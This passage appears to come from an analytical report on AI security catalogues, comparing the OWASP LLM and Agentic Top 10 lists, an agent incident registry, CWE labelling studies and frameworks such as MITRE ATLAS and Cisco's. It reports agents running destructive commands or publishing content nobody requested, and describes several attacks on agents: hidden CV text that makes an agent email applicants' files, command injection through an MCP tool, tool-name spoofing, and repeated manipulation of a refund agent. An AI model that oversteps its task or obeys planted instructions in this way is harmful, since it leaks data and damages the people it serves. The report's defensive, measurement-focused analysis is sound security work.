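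The low count could mean that the defences are working, as Patel and Invicti both infer, or that few attackers tried. We can't tell which from the count alone, so we need separate evidence that the defences are good before crediting them.

OWASP's own experts have made this harder to believe. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now commonly considered unavoidable, and that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect their techniques. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June. Invicti endorses the defence effect but also describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route. If attackers are improving faster than defences, more of their exploits should be reaching the databases.

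OWASP could reply that injections often fool the model, but the surrounding system then prevents any harm. This is a better version of the argument, because limits on permissions work even when detection fails. But excessive agency ranked so high in the incident records that many applications evidently still have more access than they need. The "mature teams" in OWASP's passage may be containing their injections, but less mature teams should then be producing plenty of incidents.

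There are other explanations that don't depend on defences at all:

- CVE records cover distributed software, so an attack on a bank's own chatbot usually has no place in them.
- Victims may not notice the attack, or may notice the stolen data without discovering how it left.
- The classifiers may have filed injections under the harm they caused.

Each of these would also make the public count too low. They support OWASP's conclusion that the records understate prompt injection, but not its explanation for the undercount.

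Finally, practitioners may overrate the risk. They have seen prompt injection at the top of two previous lists, the demonstrations are memorable, and some of the voters presumably work for companies that sell protection against it. Patel describes the vote as a measure of what practitioners are worried about and focused on, and people don't always worry in proportion to the damage. The low count can't show a trend on its own, so it doesn't support the testing firm Citadelo's conclusion in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that real exploitation is becoming rarer.

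The two views predict different things, and companies could collect most of the evidence needed to choose between them.

| Evidence | If defences keep the count low | If the vote overrates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts in applications' logs | Many, with nearly all blocked or contained | Few |
| Poorly defended applications with similar data and tools | Far more successful attacks | Hardly any more |
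| New routes, such as images, before defences exist | A burst of successful attacks | Little change |

The logs would be the most useful. Suppose a mail provider examines ten million messages and finds 2,000 with instructions planted for an AI assistant, only three of which had any effect. That would be strong evidence for the defence effect. If it found only three such messages and all three had an effect, the number of incidents would be the same, but the defences would not explain why it was low. An outside team should do the comparison with poorly defended applications, because companies that neglect their defences are likely to neglect their logs too.

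Laboratory tests can measure how many attacks a safeguard stops, but not how many criminals are attempting them. AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. Researchers can run the attacks with and without a safeguard and compare the results.

Even if defences were shown to explain the low incident count for prompt injection, OWASP would still have to choose what the list ranks. A team that hasn't built any defences needs to know how dangerous prompt injection is without them, so first place is probably right for that reader. A team with good defences wants to know where the next month of work would prevent the most harm, and a low incident count helps it decide, whatever the cause.

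### What the Agent Incident Registry counted

The Agent Incident Registry is documented more carefully than most collections. Researchers at the software company Anaconda compiled it and froze a version for analysis on 5 September 2026. It has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry*, the paper that describes it, discloses that the authors' employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

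The authors searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and removed 115 duplicates by merging reports of the same event. Every record needed a working link and a word-for-word quotation that established what had happened. They left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they couldn't retrieve a source for them. They also excluded deepfakes, studies of biased output, and tricks that merely get a chatbot to write something forbidden.

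One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check would have caught slips but doesn't tell us whether two people working separately would have agreed. The paper therefore reports no agreement figure. The researchers searched in English, so they probably missed events elsewhere.

The most useful label distinguishes between harm that a real party suffered and harm that somebody only showed to be possible. The Replit database deletion is in the first group and EchoLeak is in the second. Some cases are hard to classify. In one research demonstration, the attack code ran on the computers of 16 people who hadn't consented, so the authors counted it as real harm.

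A second label records who or what acted. In 380 records, the AI system acted. In 69 it was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in two a researcher only drew out a response. People were harmed in 31 of the 36 cases where a person acted on the output. This fits the suspicion that the public mostly hears about bad advice after it has hurt someone.

The authors' main results concern 336 records in which a generative system, one that produces text or other content, took the action. (The other 44 of the 380 involve systems such as self-driving vehicles.) Harm occurred in 81 of the 336, or 24%. That percentage depends almost entirely on how the events became public:

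| How the event became public | All records | With harm | Generative system acted | With harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Disclosure of a flaw to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) | 336 | 81 (24%) |

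Researchers normally report a flaw to a vendor before anyone gets hurt, while failures in ordinary use tend to become public because they hurt someone. The 24% share of reports involving harm is mostly a result of mixing these two kinds of report. If researchers had published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would have dropped to 19%, even though no agent would have become safer.

A single prolific author can have the same effect. The security blog Embrace The Red is the largest source and supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved harm. Without it, the share of records involving harm rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Resampling the records by source to allow for this dependence gave a range of 15% to 38%. That range describes only the uncertainty within the collection and doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in general.

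These records don't establish that autonomy is dangerous, though there are good reasons to think it may be. The share of records with harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for partly autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But more than half of the records for fully autonomous agents come from attacks in real use or safety failures, compared with fewer than a tenth of those for assistants. When the authors gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Agents that need approval have only two records from real attacks and safety failures combined, far too few to judge whether approval works.

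The registry can't settle the argument about the defence effect either. OWASP's explanation needs evidence of safeguards that worked, but for 390 of the 487 records, the source doesn't describe how the safeguards performed. According to the registry, "controls that hold are seldom reported".

The registry does give good reason to look beyond attacks. Of its 81 harmful cases, 34 had no attacker, including some in which agents ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to publish. The registry's paper compares it with InjecAgent, a test that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to produce 1,054 cases. Those cases cover three of the registry's 12 types of system, and every one involves an attacker, so an agent could pass the whole test and still delete a customer's database by mistake.

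### Why incident counts are not failure rates

To calculate how often agents fail, we need the number of failures and the number of occasions on which an agent could have failed. An incident database has only some of the failures. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = agent runs × failures per run × share of failures that become public

Suppose one product completes a million runs a month and fails once in 10,000 runs, and 20% of its 100 failures become public. A second product completes ten million runs a month and fails once in 50,000, and 10% of its 200 failures become public. Each product gets 20 records, so nobody could tell from the database that the first fails five times as often per run.

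The same problem affects comparisons between risks and between years. Reports of excessive agency could double because agents overstepped more often, because twice as many companies installed them, or because journalists became interested. The registry also counts each record once, so a campaign that hit thousands of companies has the same weight as one investor's deleted database.

NASA collects voluntary safety reports from pilots and others, and warns that they can't be used to estimate how often problems occur overall or to establish a stable trend. Aviation authorities at least know how many flights took place. No comparable public count exists for AI agent runs, and it isn't obvious what to count, since one run may involve a single e-mail or several hundred actions.

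The Web Top 10 partly avoids the problem, because its contributors report how many applications they tested as well as how many had a weakness. OWASP could ask companies that test LLM applications for the same two numbers. That would show how many applications are open to prompt injection, though not how often anyone attacks them. To show how often attacks happen, operators would have to publish the number of runs along with the attacks and failures they detected, and most have little commercial reason to do so.

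Until such numbers exist, OWASP is right to give incident records a minority of the weight. They are much better at showing that something happens than how often. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a risk belongs on the list, or that an entry's advice has a gap, and no vote should overrule it. But the order of the entries depends on frequencies that neither the votes nor the databases can establish. A security team would learn more from the two rankings side by side than from the combined one. A large gap between them, as with prompt injection and misinformation, would be a reason for the team to check its own logs before deciding which risk to work on first.

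## Do different people sort the same flaw into the same category?

Incident counts like OWASP's depend on a person or classifier putting each record in the right category. A company comparing test reports from two suppliers also depends on this. If one tester files a leaked document under prompt injection and another files the same leak under sensitive information disclosure, using OWASP's names hasn't helped them understand each other.

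Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, tested how consistently two people apply the LLM Top 10. They used GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source packages. A search for words such as "gpt", "langchain" and "mcp" found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, affecting 133 packages. Some packages had little to do with language models, so the authors sorted them by purpose:

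- 84 packages would be pointless without a language model. They had 226 advisories.
- 16 were general tools that LLM systems often use, such as vector databases. They had 34.
- 33 were unrelated, and the authors set their 35 advisories aside.

Two authors independently labelled 100 advisories drawn at random from the remaining 260, using the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10 and a written guideline. They could give an advisory several labels, or call it "miscellaneous" if no category fitted. Their agreement was 0.76 by Cohen's kappa and 0.95 by Gwet's AC1. They then settled their differences by discussion.

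In the final labels, 44 advisories came under supply chain, 20 under excessive agency, 18 under prompt injection, 17 each under sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption, 12 under improper output handling, 7 under poisoning, and one under vector weaknesses. None came under system prompt leakage or misinformation. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label. Judging from the published counts, roughly one advisory in six fitted none of the ten categories, though the paper doesn't give that number.

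### Why kappa and AC1 differ

Two people will sometimes agree by luck. If both answer "no" to nearly everything, they will agree on nearly everything, even if neither has read the advisories. Agreement statistics correct for this:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 are both 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose one person puts a share *a* of the advisories in a category and the other puts a share *b* there. Kappa takes chance agreement to be ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is how often they would agree if each answered at random at their usual rate. AC1 uses 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of a and b. AC1 is based on the idea that people guess only on hard cases, and that a category both people nearly always reject probably has few of them.

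This table applies both to invented labels for 100 advisories.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 42 | 5 |
| Only one says yes (two each) | 4 | 4 |
| Both say no | 54 | 91 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement, kappa | 51% | 87% |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 49% | 13% |
| **Kappa** | **0.92** | **0.69** |
| **AC1** | **0.92** | **0.95** |

The two people disagree on four advisories in each column. For the common category, kappa and AC1 match. For the rare one, most of the agreement counts as chance under kappa, but hardly any does under AC1.

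Kappa, at 0.76, is the more informative of the study's two figures because it better reflects disagreement about the rare category. Anyone who wants to count or compare flaws in that category will care most about the nine advisories that at least one person put there, and the two people agreed on only five of those. AC1's supporters have a point, though, that it seems harsh to treat 91 shared rejections as mostly luck.

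Shifat and colleagues don't explain how they calculated a single score when an advisory could have several labels. If each person had chosen one category out of ten, the kappa of 0.76 and the AC1 of 0.95 would probably have been close together. The large gap suggests that the researchers treated each advisory as ten yes-or-no questions, most of which had an obvious answer of no. The final labels contain 136 yeses in 1,000 such questions. At that rate, the kappa corresponds to about 56 disagreements and the AC1 to about 38. These are rough estimates, but either would be a fair number of disagreements for 100 advisories.

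Even so, a kappa of 0.76 is good for categories this broad. The labellers were co-authors working from their own detailed guideline, so two strangers with only OWASP's document would probably agree less. Giving the same advisories to testers at several companies would be a harder test. Agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two people who follow the same guideline can make the same mistake.

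Agreement scores for each category would help more than an overall score. Unbounded consumption looks easy to separate from the other categories, because at least 13 of its 17 advisories have no other label. Improper output handling looks much harder, because 11 of its 12 advisories are also labeled prompt injection, excessive agency or both.

### Did the advisories show any new kinds of flaw?

The paper concludes that there is "no evidence of new implementation-level weakness classes specific to LLM systems". The 295 advisories involved 99 types of weakness from MITRE's CWE catalogue. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. (Deserialisation turns stored data back into program objects, and hostile data can make this step run an attacker's code.) SQL injection, the mistake in LiteLLM, had 11 cases.

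These numbers are good evidence that programmers of LLM packages mostly make familiar mistakes, which existing scanners and code reviews can look for. But they are weak evidence against new types of mistake, because whoever labels an advisory picks a type from MITRE's catalogue, so a mistake without precedent gets the nearest existing label.

The catalogue had two entries for generative AI throughout the period, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, which the advisories could have shown. Neither is among the ten most common types, and the paper doesn't report whether either is among the other 89. But in an April 2025 version of *CWE-1426*, MITRE told people to use an older label, command injection, for most prompt injection attacks. Command injection is also the type that most often accompanies the prompt injection label in the study's sample. Some of the continuity in the study's findings may therefore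 come from MITRE's advice.

In its defence, MITRE reasonably points out that many flaws reported as prompt injection look like ordinary injection, except that the hostile text reaches the vulnerable component through the model's output. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which the attacker's text sits in a database until a later query uses it.

One way to decide between the labels is to check whether the usual fix would work. If a program pastes a model's output into a system command, keeping data separate from the command removes the flaw, and the old label is right. If planted text causes a model to e-mail a file with a tool it is allowed to use, the program may already build its commands correctly, in which case the standard fix for command injection wouldn't help. Researchers could look for new types of flaw by reading the code changes that fixed each one and grouping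 them before looking at the CWE labels.

### Does supply chain really account for 44%?

Every advisory in the study concerns a package that other developers install. To those developers, any flaw in the package is a supply chain problem, so the supply chain category was almost certain to get a large share of the advisories. The paper's definition of the category covers risks from "compromised models, data, tools, or dependencies". All 100 advisories qualify if "compromised" includes any component with a flaw, but probably very few do if it means that somebody tampered with the component.

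The weakness types suggest that the labellers often used the broader meaning. The most frequent types in the supply chain group are operating system command injection, with nine cases, and missing authentication, with six. These are usually mistakes by the package's programmers. OWASP's category for such a mistake depends on who is classifying it, because the company that wrote the package would call it a flaw in its product, while a company that installs the package would call it a supply chain risk.

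The 44% therefore describes how flaws in LLM packages look to people who install them. It doesn't show how much of an LLM application's risk comes from suppliers, and a sample of companies' own applications would probably give a lower figure. The order of the next few categories is also uncertain. Excessive agency, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption are only three advisories apart, so another random sample of 100 could easily have changed their order.

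### One advisory, two kinds of label

One advisory in the study concerns a starter kit for building MCP servers, which give models access to tools. The kit includes a tool that reports which program is using a given network port. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-54994*, a record in a database of open-source flaws, versions before 0.0.13 passed the tool's input to a function that runs system commands. Someone who supplied a port number followed by a command could make the server run that command. The flaw's severity is 9.3 out of 10. GitHub classified it as CWE-78, operating system command injection, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54994*.

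A programmer can tell from that label what went wrong in the code and how to repair it. The repair is to make the tool accept only a number and pass it to the system as a separate value. Nothing in the label indicates that a language model is involved.

Shifat and colleagues use this advisory to illustrate a chain of prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. An attacker's text influences what the model passes to the tool, and the server runs it without any check. This chain also describes how the attack arrives. The attacker may not need access to the server, because a web page that the agent reads could carry the text. An operator who had only restricted logins to the server would still be exposed.

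Two careful people could disagree about whether this flaw counts as excessive agency, and OWASP's definition doesn't clearly settle it. The tool had a modest purpose, and a coding mistake, not a design decision, let the model run other commands. But a tool that only needs to look up a port arguably shouldn't start a command shell at all.

Neither kind of label covers the facts that would largely determine the damage, such as which files the server's account can reach and whether a person has to approve each tool call. They also leave out a problem specific to starter kits, which is that updating the kit would not fix any copies of the faulty tool that developers have put in their own servers.

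CWE labels aren't fully consistent either. The study's opening example is a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software. GitHub's record, which GCVE's *GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025) reproduces, labels it as both template injection and code injection. *CVE-2025-25362* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists only code injection. Both choices are defensible, but a count of template injection flaws would include this one if it used GitHub's labels and not if it used INCIBE's.

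### MITRE's entries for generative AI

CWE-1426 covers products that fail to check a generative model's output properly. It roughly matches OWASP's entry on improper output handling, which MITRE cites as a reference. MITRE's AI working group wrote it in June and July 2024 and chose to publish quickly and improve it later. MITRE discourages assigning it to actual vulnerabilities because the entry may change and people often misinterpret it. Analysts should first look for a more familiar cause, such as code injection if the output goes straight into something that runs code.

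CWE-1427 is the nearest equivalent to OWASP's prompt injection entry, LLM01, but it is narrower. It dates from November 2024, and analysts are allowed to assign it. It describes a product that builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE notes that a different CWE entry might be needed for jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its restrictions) or for text from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. The e-mail attacks that worry OWASP most could therefore fall outside CWE-1427.

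MITRE classifies CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection and rates cleaning the user's input as a highly effective remedy, which seems optimistic. Cleaning works in MITRE's example, where the only valid input is a CWE number, but an assistant that summarises e-mail has to accept ordinary sentences, which can include an attacker's instructions.

CWE-1434 covers unsafe settings, such as a high "temperature", which makes a model's output more random. MITRE's entry gives the example of a coding assistant that becomes more likely to invent package names. This overlaps with the misinformation category, for which Singh and colleagues found no equivalent CWE. MITRE had no clear real-world examples when it published the entry in September 2025.

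MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, a selection published in April 2026, lists 17 weaknesses relevant to AI products. Thirteen are common in all kinds of software. The other four are these three entries and an older one about how altered images or sounds can fool recognition systems. The October 2026 version of MITRE's whole catalogue added 16 weaknesses, but the list of changes suggests that none of them joined the AI-specific group.

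The April selection also gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges. That covers excessive permissions but not excessive autonomy.

Researchers and MITRE have matched OWASP's categories to CWE types in quite different ways:

| 2025 LLM category | Singh and colleagues | Most frequent in Shifat and colleagues' sample | MITRE's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
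| Prompt injection | Several injection types, including CWE-1427 | Command injection, cross-site scripting | CWE-1427 or command injection |
| Improper output handling | Improper encoding, unsafe deserialisation | Command injection, including into the operating system | Code injection or improper encoding |
| Excessive agency | Missing authorisation, missing authentication | Command injection, including into the operating system | Unnecessary privileges |

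For excessive agency, the three columns have nothing in common, partly because Singh and colleagues looked for the closest match in meaning, whereas Shifat and colleagues counted which types occurred together. A crosswalk can mislead if it treats either relationship as equivalence. For example, a vendor could claim that its scanner covers excessive agency because it finds command injection, even though the scanner never checks what the agent is allowed to do.

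Analysts rarely use the new CWE entries. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in August 2026, and its *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* listed three under CWE-1426. Shifat and colleagues found 18 cases of prompt injection in a sample of just 100 advisories. The definitions differ, but anyone who counted prompt injection by its CWE number would miss most of it. This is another reason to distrust low counts in public databases.

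Similar attacks also get different numbers. In February 2025, a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to extract a private issue from GitLab, a code-hosting product, was filed under CWE-1427, which describes how the attacker got in. Two months later, a flaw that leaked data through prompt injection in the chat software Mattermost was filed under CWE-1426, which describes the missing check. The Mattermost label makes some sense, because the product had failed to restrict which addresses the model could contact.

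### One label or several?

OWASP's agentic categories have the same problem. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to shortlist applicants, and one CV contains hidden text telling it to email the other applicants' files to an outside address. The agent does so with its normal mail tool. The attacker changed the agent's goal (ASI01), and the agent used a permitted tool to do damage (ASI02). Two labellers who agree on the facts could therefore choose different categories.

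Goal hijack and tool misuse overlap because the first describes a cause and the second describes what the agent did next, but each can occur without the other. If the hidden text only made the agent recommend the wrong applicant, that would be goal hijack without tool misuse. An agent that deleted the applications because it misread an ambiguous request would be misusing a tool without having been hijacked.

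Exclusive categories are practical because each case counts once, the shares add up to 100%, and one team is responsible for each problem. When labellers can choose several categories, a category's count can grow just because they apply it freely. Some will also choose so many that the labels stop being useful, as when OWASP filed a browser agent flaw under seven of its ten agentic entries.

But someone has to decide which label to count, and that choice can change the totals a lot. If the study counted each advisory only under the earliest step in the chain, with prompt injection first, improper output handling would fall from 12 advisories to at most two. If it counted only the latest step, prompt injection would fall from 18 to at most five. A manager who saw the second table might cancel the work on prompt injection, even though the flaws were the same.

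Giving a flaw several labels also preserves information that defenders need. In the recruiter's case, the company could screen CVs for hidden text or stop the agent from mailing outsiders. Defenders who saw the flaw labelled only as goal hijack would think of screening CVs but might miss the limit on outside mail, which is probably the more reliable safeguard.

The best arrangement is probably one main label for the root cause, chosen under a published rule, with further labels for the later steps. The Agent Incident Registry already has written rules for assigning the agentic codes, and other collections could write similar ones. People who count incidents would use the main label, and people who design defences would use all the labels.

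MITRE already describes some flaws as chains, which keep the order of events that a set of labels loses. In one of its examples, prompt injection (CWE-1427) leads to code injection (CWE-94) in a library that turns questions into database queries. For types that overlap without one leading to the other, the October 2026 version of the catalogue adds a formal "Overlaps" relation, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). OWASP could mark ASI01 and ASI02 in a similar way and add a few worked examples showing when to use each label and when to use both.

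## What do the lists leave out, and do other catalogues fill the gaps?

Even careful users of the lists can't label a risk that has no category. The broadest attempt to find such gaps is *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a March 2026 response to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper, written at the non-profit Crew Scaler, scores 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together.

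For each threat, a framework got 1 point for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. A threat counted as covered if the framework scored at least 2. OWASP's agentic work covered the most threats, 65.3%. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of threats for the top four frameworks and the lowest one.

| Framework | Direct remedy (3) | Indirect (2) | Minimal (1) | Coverage |
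|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic work | 28 | 98 | 67 | 65.3% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 9 | 111 | 73 | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services authors | 6 | 114 | 73 | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 19 | 83 | 91 | 52.8% |
| Defense Innovation Unit's AI guidelines | 0 | 12 | 181 | 6.2% |

OWASP covers only six more threats than the two frameworks ranked behind it. It has at least three times as many direct remedies as either, but still offers one for only about one threat in seven. Its 65.3% score is for five documents together, including the long threat taxonomy and guidance for developers, so a company that reads only the ten entries of the Agentic Top 10 would get less coverage.

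### The weakest areas

Non-determinism had the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1. A non-deterministic model can respond differently to the same input, which makes security tests less reliable. If a refund agent resists a manipulative message 99 times out of 100, a tester who sends that message 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failure, but an attacker who sends it 500 times can expect about five refunds.

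None of the ten agentic entries deals with this problem directly. Google's guidance on agents, another of the 16 frameworks, comes closer by putting a policy check in ordinary code outside the model, so the check returns the same result every time. The agent may still request the wrong refund, but the check will block it on the 500th attempt as well as the first.

Data leakage came second to last, with an average of 1.34. The threats with the least coverage involve unusual channels, such as GPU memory or traffic patterns between servers. This gap is less convincing because the study didn't score the LLM Top 10, which ranks sensitive information disclosure second. A team that uses both of OWASP's AI lists, as OWASP recommends, probably has better coverage of data leakage than the study suggests.

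### A claim that doesn't add up

The study's abstract also states that "No reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category." That claim and the 65.3% figure can't both be right. A framework that covered at most half of the threats in each category would cover at most half of all 193, or 96 threats, but OWASP covers 126, and four other frameworks also exceed 50% overall.

The category averages lead to the same conclusion. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 threats in the identity and provenance category, or about 41 points in total. Minimal guidance on every threat would total 19 points, so OWASP has 22 extra. Each threat can add at most two extra points, so at least 11 of the 19, a majority, must score above the minimum.

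The intended claim may have been about the 16 frameworks as a group. A caption in the paper states that no category reaches the average at which most of the *frameworks* give meaningful coverage, which is compatible with one of them doing well. In a smaller error, the text lists OWASP as the leader in five of the nine categories, but the accompanying table shows it leading in four, one of them a three-way tie.

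### Where the 193 threats came from

These slips are easy to correct, but the way the authors found the threats is a more serious problem. They wrote an 86-chapter description of how agent systems work and had a generative AI model look for threats in each part. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which they organised into the 193 items.

The prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed from the risks of a single agent, and a model told to find a difference will usually give one even when there isn't a real one. For example, one candidate threat is a hostile browser extension that captures the keystrokes a person uses to approve requests, which could happen just as easily to somebody with one agent.

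The paper's method section mentions one expert reviewer, a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. Checking 1,700 candidates at five minutes each would take 142 hours. The section doesn't describe any test of whether two people would score the frameworks the same way. Agreement matters a lot here because whether a threat counts as covered depends on whether the guidance is rated "minimal" or "moderate, indirect".

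The totals also depend on how finely each subject is divided into threats. Non-determinism has 34 threats and injection has seven, so a framework with perfect advice on injection would gain less than four percentage points from it. Most security teams would want injection to carry more weight than non-determinism.

The study found five threats that no framework covers even indirectly. Three concern specialised planning methods, Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks, which many companies' agents don't use. A fourth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all category, so a framework probably couldn't provide a specific remedy for it.

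The authors acknowledge some of this, describing the threats as plausible attack routes, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and the project as unfinished. The catalogue could supply questions for a design review. OWASP's first place is believable, since many of the other frameworks are older or serve a different purpose, such as a 2021 guide for government auditors. But the 65.3% does not measure how well OWASP's advice protects anyone, so it shouldn't be used in sales presentations.

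### Are ten entries too few?

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has a more basic objection, that OWASP limits its AI lists "intentionally (and narrowly)" to ten risks (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*). Chang and colleagues find that the lists include little about the stages of development before release or about harmful content, and that they describe each attack in too little detail, which makes the entries difficult to turn into controls.

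Cisco's own framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The extra detail can help testers. For example, one subtechnique, trusted agent spoofing, includes an attacker registering a malicious tool with the same name as a genuine database tool but a higher priority. Agents that ask for the database tool then get the malicious one. A tester can test for this in an afternoon by registering a harmless duplicate and seeing which tool the agent calls. OWASP's entry on agentic supply chains covers the same general problem, but a tester using it would have to think of this variant themselves.

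One objection to longer catalogues is that people will read ten entries but not 112. Chang and colleagues partly concede this when they praise OWASP for turning scattered research into "accessible, testable categories". At half a day per subtechnique, a team would need 56 working days to cover all 112. A small company with a week to spare will get more out of a short list of priorities. Nobody seems to have tested whether shorter AI security lists get more use, but the history of the Web Top 10 and its longer companion standard makes it likely.

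A more detailed catalogue isn't necessarily easier to act on, either. Chang and colleagues write that their first release doesn't yet fully map objectives to controls, and they see much the same weakness in OWASP's lists. A large catalogue is also harder to keep consistent. The body of their report lists technique AITech-1.3 as multi-agent prompt injection, but the appendix lists it as goal manipulation. Objective OB-002 is data theft in one place and jailbreaking in another. If a company filed its test results under these codes, two of its teams could easily mean different things by the same code.

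The comparison table in Cisco's report should also be read with care. It rates Cisco's framework, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP and the AI industry's own guidelines on seven points that Cisco chose, and only Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven. The table's "no" for OWASP on attacks through images and sound is out of date, since the 2026 LLM Top 10 includes them under prompt injection. Its "no" for ATLAS on agents and tools was already wrong when Cisco published the table, as MITRE had added techniques for agents that autumn.

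Cisco's criticism is correct for a company that uses only an OWASP list. But it is a poor reason not to have a short list, because people can use one alongside a longer catalogue, as they already do with the Web Top 10 and CWE.

### What the other catalogues are for

The main alternatives differ from OWASP's lists in purpose as well as length.

| Catalogue | Main purpose | Size | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
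| MITRE ATLAS | Describing how attackers proceed, for defenders and testers | 16 tactics, about 84 techniques, 42 case studies (November 2025) | A ranking; detailed advice on monitoring |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Defining terms for attacks on machine learning | A taxonomy, with no fixed number of entries | A ranking; much guidance on putting it into practice |
| Cisco's framework (December 2025) | Planning tests and classifying threats in detail | 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques | A short starting point; a full set of controls |
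| OWASP's MCP list (beta) | Securing connections between models and tools | 10 entries | Anything outside MCP |

ATLAS is the most useful complement to a Top 10 for people who defend running systems. It divides an attack into stages, from studying the target to stealing data, and lists the techniques attackers use at each stage. MITRE (2026) applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks. OWASP's categories don't show the order of events, so they are hard to use for this kind of analysis.

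MITRE (2026) has also started to develop exercises based on ATLAS. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets a team choose which model to test. MITRE plans to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks.

OWASP could also copy ATLAS's maturity labels. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), each technique now has a label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. OWASP's agentic list supports its entries with a mixture of demonstrations, disclosed flaws and actual harm, and readers have to work out which is which. Because ATLAS includes "Feasible" techniques, the security vendor Akto's claim that every ATLAS technique traces back to something that actually happened is true only if laboratory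 experiments count.

ATLAS is growing quickly, from 66 techniques in September 2025 to roughly 84 in November, by Akto's count. The security company Zenity contributed to the first 14 techniques and subtechniques that focus on agents. The study of 16 frameworks scored the spring 2025 release, which had none of these, so its 52.8% for ATLAS is probably too low for the current version.

NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is more of a reference work. For predictive systems, which classify or forecast, it defines evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), poisoning, and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, it covers supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks, and indirect prompt injection. It also describes remedies, such as checking files' digital fingerprints and isolating retrieved content.

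The predictive half fills a gap, because OWASP's two AI lists deal with language models and agents. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease. In a membership inference attack, someone queries the model to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If it was, the attacker has learnt the diagnosis. The hospital's model may not produce text, and its security team would find little about this attack in a list for chatbots. NIST's taxonomy gives the team a precise term for the attack. However, Chang and colleagues find that the taxonomy puts less emphasis on applying its terms in practice, and they note that NIST doesn't present them as exhaustive.

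OWASP also publishes narrower lists, including one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It describes the MCP list as a beta release in pilot testing, so the entries could still change. Most of them are familiar: stolen access tokens, excessive permissions, poisoned tools, supply chain attacks, command injection and prompt injection.

Two of the MCP entries have no equivalent in the Agentic Top 10. "Lack of Audit and Telemetry" (MCP08) covers missing records of what agents did, a threat that OWASP's longer taxonomy includes. "Shadow MCP Servers" (MCP09) covers servers that employees set up without the security team's knowledge, often with default passwords. A company that secures every agent it knows about can still lose data through a server that a developer started for an experiment and forgot.

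OWASP has another narrow list for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Separate advice on skills makes sense because a skill's text alone can do harm, and a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss it. In the Agentic Top 10, though, a malicious skill is mainly a supply chain problem.

### When another list helps

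The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), which suggests that teams assess ATLAS, finds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or address them only as a formality. This finding supports having one shared vocabulary rather than seven.

Prompt injection is LLM01 in the LLM Top 10, the main cause of ASI01 in the Agentic Top 10, MCP06 in the MCP list, and two techniques in Cisco's framework. A supplier might report a finding under one of these codes to a customer who tracks another. Crosswalks are used to translate between them.

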